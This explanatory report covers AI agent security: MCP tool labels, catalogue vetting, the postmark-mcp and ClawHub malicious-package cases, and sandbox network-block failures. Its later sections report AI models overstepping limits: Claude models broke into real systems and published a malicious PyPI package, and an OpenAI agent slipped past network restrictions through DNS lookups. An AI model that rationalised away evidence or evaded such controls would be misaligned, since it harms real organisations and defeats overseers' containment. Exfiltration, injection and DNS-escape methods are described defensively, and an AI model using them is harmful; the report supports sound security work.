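For connectors in Claude, Anthropic also considers what each tool does. Developers who submit a connector to Anthropic's directory must add labels, called annotations in MCP, to each tool. Claude can run tools labeled read-only without asking each time, but always asks before using one labeled destructive.

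The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) says that programs should treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also requires the user's explicit consent before any tool call, but notes that the protocol cannot enforce this. The July 2026 edition's guidance on tools recommends that a person always be able to deny a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

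Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a program could use a label it could not trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each program decide how much weight to give it. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive and in contact with the outside world. In practice, most programs trust any server the user has installed, so the labels add little protection against a dishonest one.

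A tool correctly labelled read-only can still leak data. Searching an issue tracker changes nothing, but whoever runs the server receives the search terms, and a hijacked agent could put an access key in them. A network rule that allows only GET requests has the same weakness. Claude's Research feature, which searches many sources for an answer, can call connector tools without further approval. Anthropic advises users to turn off tools that can write before using Research with custom connectors, but search tools stay on and could still leak data.

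The maintainers also point out that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. An email search is fairly harmless alone, but it could supply the private data in Willison's lethal trifecta if another tool can send messages. Several proposals, including one written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for sensitive data and untrusted content. A program could use these labels to require approval once a session had read something untrusted. But the maintainers say that anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration should use network controls or a sandbox.

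### What three catalogues check

Users can also judge a tool by where they found it. Anthropic's Connectors Directory has two labels, Verified and Community. A connector that a user adds by its address is Custom, and Anthropic has not reviewed it.

Anthropic automatically scans each submission for policy compliance and lists it as Community by default. If a connector seems especially useful, Anthropic may then select it for Verified review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change their tools afterward. The checkmark is mainly evidence of quality and usefulness, though a user could easily take it as a promise of safety.

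Some of the directory's rules do help with security. Anthropic rejects tools that handle both reading and writing, a combination that would make a read-only label meaningless. It also rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions or instructions for Claude to ignore other tools, and it requires each description to match what the tool does.

The Verified and Community labels have little effect on what a connector can do. Only Verified connectors can show embedded websites, but both kinds run tools the same way. Anthropic also makes every connector in the directory eligible for recommendation during a chat, including Community connectors that nobody has reviewed in depth. Claude shows a reminder before the user connects one of these.

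If a custom connector's address is on the same domain as a service in the directory, Claude shows that service's name and branding instead of the Custom label. Anthropic's example is a workspace on Workato, an automation service. When a domain hosts many customers' servers, as *.amazonaws.com does, the branding identifies the host and not the person who built the tool.

**The official MCP Registry** checks much less. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry removes malware, spam and servers that do not work, but keeps servers with known security flaws. To verify publishers' names, Model Context Protocol requires them to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain under which they list a server. An npm package must also name its registry listing, according to Vaquill AI (2026), which publishes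 a server there, so a publisher cannot simply claim someone else's package.

The registry relies on package registries such as npm, and on the catalogues that copy its entries, to check the code. That would be reasonable if they did check it, but anyone can publish on npm.

Docker examines the code of the servers in its **MCP Catalog**. It ties each server it builds to a commit, an exact revision of the source code (Docker, 2025). Every night an automated process looks for newer revisions and proposes an update, which Claude Code and Codex review for risky behavior. A critical finding blocks the update, while a high or medium one produces only a warning. As of December 2025, people still read the reports, but Docker planned to eventually approve most updates automatically. An icon shows whether a server comes from a "known publisher" or the community, but Docker reviews the code in both cases.

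Malicious code could contain instructions aimed at the reviewing agents, so Docker gives them a read-only copy of the code and no internet access, and keeps its keys outside their container. These measures protect Docker well, but a hijacked agent could still write a favorable report on malicious code, which is the failure that would matter to users.

| Catalogue and label | What the check examines | What it leaves open |
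|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Verified | Whether each tool works and met the policy when reviewed | Security audit; later changes |
| Anthropic, Community | Policy compliance, by automatic scan | In-depth review; later changes |
| Official MCP Registry | Whether the publisher controls the name | Whether the code is safe |
| Docker MCP Catalog | The code of each new revision, and who publishes it | Flaws the reviewers miss; the data a tool returns |

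### postmark-mcp: a package that changed after adoption

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it described as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, an npm package called postmark-mcp, let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Its first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include password resets and invoices.

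Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. Koi found that the developer had copied Postmark's public code and used the same name for the package. It would have been useful to check whether he had any right to use Postmark's name. Confirming his identity would not have helped much, because he appeared to be a real software engineer with legitimate projects under his own name.

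Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to September 15 and the latest, 1.0.18, to September 17. The clean period lasted about two days, so the developer may well have planned the change from the start. Koi instead presents the case as a slow betrayal, in which a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious.

Koi's estimate of the damage is also weak. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave about 300 organizations. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports about 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Some of those were presumably clean versions, and one organization can download a package many times. Nobody has published a count of actual victims.

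This attack is harder for network controls to stop than the Files API case, where the proxy could reject the attacker's API key. Here, the server sent each email to Postmark's real service with the user's own token, so the host, path and credential were all correct, and Postmark delivered the extra copy. Snyk advised users to block the attacker's domain at egress, but that would not have stopped the copies, because the user's machine never had to connect to that domain. Snyk's advice to search email logs for the hidden recipient was more useful.

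Asking the user to approve the email would not have helped either. In the code that Snyk published, the agent supplies the recipient, subject and text, and the server adds the hidden copy afterward, so an approval prompt would have shown a normal email. The server's reply to the agent also listed only the intended recipient.

The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, marks the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. A company could find any remaining copies by regularly checking its installed packages against such a database.

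### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Some skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, were already harmful before any update. Around the start of February 2026, Koi used an OpenClaw agent named Alex to check all 2,857 skills on the marketplace, and researcher Oren Yomtov validated the findings. Koi (2026) counted 341 malicious skills, about 12%, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign.

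Most of those 335 skills looked professional and offered something popular, such as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube summaries. Their instructions required the user to first install another program, which was malware. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the version for Apple computers as Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other private data. Another 29 skills had names similar to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it.

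The remaining six skills used other methods. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which could contain keys, to webhook.site, the request-logging site from the Antigravity case.

The marketplace initially responded quickly. According to Secure Blink, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills on February 2 or 3, within about a day of the audit. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, was in place by February 6. Koi also gave ClawHub the full list of malicious skills for removal.

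By February 16, Koi's count had more than doubled to 824, but the marketplace had grown faster, to more than 10,700 skills, so the share fell to about 8%. Koi does not say how many of the 824 were still available, so the figures don't measure how well the response worked.

User reports usually arrive after someone has noticed harm, and a malware scan can miss a skill whose files contain only text if the harmful program is stored on another site. Koi offers its own checker, Clawdex, but distributes it as a skill through ClawHub, where Koi also found fake security scanners, so a user would need to know which scanner to trust before installing one.

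Some skills are dangerous without being malicious. Digital Applied also describes an audit in which Snyk found that 283 of 3,984 skills, about 7%, exposed keys or passwords to the model. A hijacked agent could leak them.

NemoClaw's baseline allows clawhub.ai, so its default deny does not block this marketplace, even under the Restricted tier. If the agent itself tried to follow a malicious skill's instructions, OpenShell would still block downloads from unlisted servers and connections to webhook.site unless the operator approved them. But many of these skills asked the user to run the installer, and NemoClaw's rules would not apply if the user did that on a laptop outside the sandbox.

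### An audited connector can carry unaudited data

A tool can also pass every check and still deliver an attack. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that contains no malware but loads a README file (a project's introductory document) containing hidden instructions. Anthropic notes that auditing a connector does not audit the data it loads.

In the bug-fix example, GitHub's connector could contain no malicious code and still deliver the stranger's bug report to the model. The connector's Verified label doesn't cover the stranger who wrote the report, and the stranger has no label of their own. Checking signatures and source code protects against malicious software, but not against instructions in the text that the software retrieves.

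Anthropic also distinguishes between local and remote tools. A user can read a local tool's code and pin its version, but a remote tool's developer can change what it does after the user approves it, without the user installing anything. Anthropic says it addresses this through ongoing review of the tools in its directory. It advises people to treat anything outside the directory as untrusted and to try it on fake data first.

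A trial with fake data is worthwhile, but it only shows what the tool does during the trial. For example, a test of postmark-mcp on its first day would have found nothing wrong.

Local tools aren't clearly safer either. postmark-mcp was a local package, and it changed for users when they installed newer versions. A local server may also be able to read files across the user's computer, while a remote one receives only what the agent sends and whatever its login permits. If the agent handles nothing sensitive, a remote server might be less risky for a tool from an unfamiliar developer.

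### Which remedies help

The main remedies address different failures, and none works in every case described here:

| Problem | Pinning the version | Limiting permissions | Inspecting results | Repeated review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful update, as in postmark-mcp | Yes, if the pinned version is clean | Little, because the tool had to send email | No, the reply looked normal | Yes, if someone reads the new code |
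| Skill that was malicious from the start | No | Partly | Rarely | Yes, if it happens before installation |
| Hidden instructions in an honest tool's data | No | Limits the damage | Often | No |
| Remote tool that changes after approval | Not available to the user | Limits the damage | Sometimes | Yes, but perhaps too late |

**Version pinning** takes little effort and would have protected anyone who stayed on an early version of postmark-mcp. Delaying updates also helps. A one-day delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, but postmark-mcp users would have needed to wait more than a week, because the harmful version appeared on September 17 and the public warnings that Snyk describes came on September 25.

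Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place, so someone still has to review and accept updates. For remote tools, pinning can give false confidence. The Model Context Protocol registry does not let publishers alter a version's entry after publication, but for a remote server the entry mainly records an address, and the developer can replace the software running there.

**Limited permissions** are the most broadly useful remedy because they still work when the other checks miss something. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data. The developer could use an OpenShell MCP rule to let an agent search the issue tracker but not post comments. Shared credentials undermine these limits, because if a team's connector uses one API key, everyone who uses the connector gets that key's full access.

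Disconnecting a tool may not end its access. Anthropic deletes its copy of the login tokens, but the tokens remain valid at the service until they expire, so a user who suspects an attack should revoke them there as well.

**Inspecting results** is the only remedy in the table that looks for hidden instructions in the data itself. In Claude Code and Cowork, proxies can check a tool's results before the model reads them, and Anthropic says a small, fast model is enough to do this. Anthropic prefers this to checking logs later, despite the delay, because a log would show only a successful, authorized call. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a similar checkpoint for both calls and replies. Attackers can still write instructions that the scanner misses, and neither approach would have caught the hidden copy that the postmark-mcp server added after receiving the call.

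Repeated review works best when the reviewer can compare two versions of the code, as in Docker's catalogue. An extra recipient is easy to notice in a short list of changes, though Docker does not report testing its reviewers on the package that added one. An outside reviewer can usually test only the behavior of a remote tool, and a dishonest developer could make the tool behave well during the test.

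For the issue tracker, the developer could combine several of these measures by running a pinned server in its own container, as in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, and giving it a read-only login and network access only to the tracker's host. This takes more work than clicking "Connect", but it puts the tool's traffic back behind an allowlist, and a hijacked agent could no longer use the tracker to post private code.

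## When a no-network setting does not block the network

In the Files API case, Anthropic's proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the rule allowed too much. Enforcement can also fail, letting some outbound traffic through even when an operator forbids all of it. Since September 2025, researchers and companies have reported such failures in a coding agent, a cloud service and the test environments of two AI laboratories.

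### The empty allowlist in Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic made Claude Code's sandbox for users' own machines generally available on October 20, 2025. The sandbox relies on sandbox-runtime, a library that Anthropic also publishes separately. Anthropic documented that an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access, but in the early versions an empty list let commands in the sandbox connect to any host.

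GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes the cause only as a bug in the sandboxing logic. The symptom fits a common programming mistake, in which a program treats an empty list of allowed domains as no restriction when the user meant to block every domain. A developer who had allowed one harmless domain would probably have been safer than one who had allowed none.

Anthropic released the fix on November 26, in version 0.0.16 of the library, so the flaw remained for about five weeks after the sandbox's general release. If the developer in the bug-fix example had chosen an empty list during that time, a hijacked agent could have sent private code to any server.

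The official severity scores are low. On CVSS, the standard scale for security flaws, GitLab lists 2.3 out of 10 under version 3.1, and *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 1.8 under version 4.0. The 2.3 score is based on the assumptions that an attacker needs high privileges on the machine and could expose only limited information. Those assumptions fit an agent badly. A stranger with no privileges can use prompt injection to get commands to run inside the sandbox. By default, those commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold cloud credentials, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Anyone who relied on the network block to keep those files from leaking had good reason to treat the flaw as serious.

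### A second flaw, and what Anthropic told users

On April 3, 2026, the vulnerability researcher Aonan Guan reported another way out of the same sandbox. The proxy and the operating system interpreted certain malformed hostnames differently, so the proxy could approve a name as part of an allowed domain while the operating system connected to a different host. In Guan's example, the allowlist contained a wildcard.

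Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. It told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found the flaw, published a fix in the library's code on March 27 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31 (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*). Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90, in April. By either date, the flaw had been in the product for more than five months.

The larger dispute is about how Anthropic notified users. Anthropic gave the second flaw no CVE identifier and, according to Guan, left it out of the release notes. The first flaw has an identifier, but it names the library, which many Claude Code users have never heard of. The Claude Code release note for that fix mentioned name resolution in the proxy and gave no security warning. The Register's story *Even Claude agrees* reports that Guan asked for a separate identifier for Claude Code and that Anthropic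 refused.

Anthropic's dates show who found the second flaw first, but they don't resolve Guan's complaint. An update fixes a flaw without alerting users to check what traffic got through or to replace keys that could have been exposed. Assigning the identifier to the library is technically reasonable because the bug was there, but Anthropic could still have warned Claude Code users directly.

Guan also argues that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one," because users without a sandbox know they have no protection. Claude Code's auto-allow mode strengthens his argument because it drops the approval prompts for sandboxed commands, so if the network block fails, the user has neither the block nor the prompts. But Guan overstates the case slightly, since the first flaw affected only some configurations and nothing in the advisory suggests that the sandbox's limits on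 files failed.

### AWS Bedrock AgentCore

Code Interpreter, a tool in Amazon's AWS Bedrock AgentCore service for building agents, runs the code an agent writes. Customers can choose a public mode with full internet access, a sandbox mode, or a VPC mode that places the tool in a private network they control. AWS originally described sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access."

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that Sandbox mode blocked ordinary connections but still looked up public domain names. As in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, these lookups can carry data to an attacker's server and return commands in the responses. BeyondTrust, a security company, used them to control a session remotely and read files from Amazon's S3 storage.

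How much an attacker could take depended on the tool's role, the set of AWS permissions it runs with. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and every password or key in its Secrets Manager. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently reported the same gap and observed that customers who trust the word "sandbox" often attach powerful roles that they would never give to a tool in public mode. The claim of complete isolation therefore made the gap more dangerous by encouraging customers to give the tool access to more valuable data.

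AWS took more than seven months to close the gap, and changed its mind twice:

- **September 1, 2025:** BeyondTrust reported the problem, and AWS reproduced it three days later.
- **November 1:** AWS deployed a fix. By November 17 it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a stronger one.
- **December 23:** AWS told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead.
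- **March 16, 2026:** BeyondTrust published its findings.
- **April 15:** AWS blocked the channel.

AWS said publicly that the service was operating as expected. Sandbox mode gives access only to S3, and the tool has to resolve domain names to reach S3. AWS recommended VPC mode to customers who need complete isolation. The developer guide now states that the tool can access S3 and perform DNS resolution.

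This reply explains why AWS left name resolution on, but not why the tool had to resolve every public name. The April fix suggests AWS could keep S3 working without the open channel, though the withdrawn fix suggests this was harder than it sounds. Changing the documentation helped new customers choose a mode, but did much less for those who had already chosen sandbox mode and had no reason to reread the description.

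AWS scored the AgentCore gap 7.5, although it allowed only name lookups. The empty allowlist in Claude Code opened the whole network but was scored 2.3, so an operator who sorted security updates by score would have put it after the AgentCore gap.

### Laboratory tests that were supposed to be offline

AI companies also depend on network isolation when they test models that can attack computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the exercises, had noticed.

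Claude models broke into real systems at three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it.

Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures. In September, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

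The prompt could not replace a network block, and it may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration. By default, a test environment should now reach only the model's API, with the API keys stored outside the environment, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.

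According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in a July cybersecurity test at OpenAI exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced network controls designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

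On September 20, an OpenAI model reached the internet despite network restrictions, through the same kind of gap as in AgentCore. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web. The web proxy blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent sent the chatbot questions through a gap in the filtering of name lookups. OpenAI's safety case, its documented argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

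The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1. It added blocks at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved domains and record types.

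OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the resulting setup, in which frontier training has no live internet access. Sandboxes limit what a model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to escape or to reach other agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI also concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors frontier models in most settings.

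A cluster with "no live internet access" can still have outside connections. After July, OpenAI kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found flaws that gave limited internet access in almost every one of these services. OpenAI's October statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), adds that the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI has fixed the flaws it found, but Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

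The result about support services matters to operators of ordinary agents because hosts for logging and sign-in look harmless on an allowlist, and several vendors add them by default.

### How to check that a block works

The most direct check is to test the deny path, which means trying a connection that the policy forbids and confirming that it fails. Most people test only whether the permitted connections work, because a build fails visibly without them. A missing block causes no error. But a simple test, such as requesting a page from an unlisted host, would have exposed only some of these failures:

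| Failure | Would a request to an unlisted host have exposed it? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, empty allowlist | Yes | The same request |
| Claude Code, malformed hostnames | No, the proxy refused ordinary unlisted names | Malformed names sent to the proxy |
| AgentCore sandbox mode | No, the connection failed as expected | Checking from outside whether lookups arrive |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Yes | The same request |
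| OpenAI, September 20 | No, the proxy blocked direct requests | Checking from outside whether lookups arrive |

In AgentCore, the connection appeared to fail from inside the sandbox even though the lookup had reached BeyondTrust's server. A tester who checks only the error message will miss this kind of gap.

One successful test is not enough, because vendors change their services. A customer who tested AgentCore in early November 2025 might have found the gap closed, but it was open again later that month. Anthropic's rule of verifying the configuration before every evaluation would catch such a reversal. For a developer who uses a coding agent every day, an automatic test at the start of each session would be a reasonable equivalent.

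**Failing closed** means that traffic stops when the control breaks. By default, Claude Code instead shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported. The failIfUnavailable setting makes it refuse to start. Anthropic presumably chose the default so that people could keep working, and the strict setting would lock out anyone on native Windows, where the sandbox doesn't run. A company that relies on the sandbox should still turn on failIfUnavailable and disable the option to retry failed commands outside the sandbox.

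OpenAI designed Control Room, a service that can halt its research jobs, to fail closed. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that if the service becomes unavailable, every request to a model is denied. One outage can therefore stop all the research jobs that depend on the service, but if requests were allowed during an outage, an attacker would have a reason to cause one.

Enforcement should also run **outside the sandbox**, where the agent's code cannot change it. OpenAI put Control Room's check in the system that serves the models because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to hold a critical protection. Running a control outside the sandbox protects it from tampering but doesn't prevent bugs in the control itself. Claude Code's network proxy runs outside its sandbox, and both flaws still occurred. A second, independent layer protects better against bugs. If a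 developer had run Claude Code in a virtual machine whose firewall allowed only the model's host, the empty-list flaw would have given a hijacked agent almost no extra access.

The AgentCore and September cases both show why operators need to control name resolution. The safest arrangement is to give code in the sandbox no general lookup service. The proxy can instead look up a host after the policy has allowed it, as in NVIDIA's OpenShell. If programs need to make their own lookups, the operator can limit those lookups to approved domains. AWS customers can do this in VPC mode with a DNS firewall, but they have to create the rules themselves after choosing that mode.

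Finally, the operator should **log refused requests**. Before the OpenAI agent found the gap in September, it tried to reach several search engines and a chatbot directly, and every request failed. A cluster of refusals like this is an early sign that an agent is looking for a way around the network block. Anthropic lets organizations route Claude Code's sandboxed traffic through their own proxy, which can record every request.

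A log of refused connections would have been empty under the first Claude Code flaw, because the sandbox refused none. Operators therefore need to record allowed connections too, and investigate any that appear under a no-network setting. They also need to keep the log outside the sandbox and have someone read it. Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching old transcripts months after the first incident. The two affected organizations it initially reached had not noticed the break-ins.
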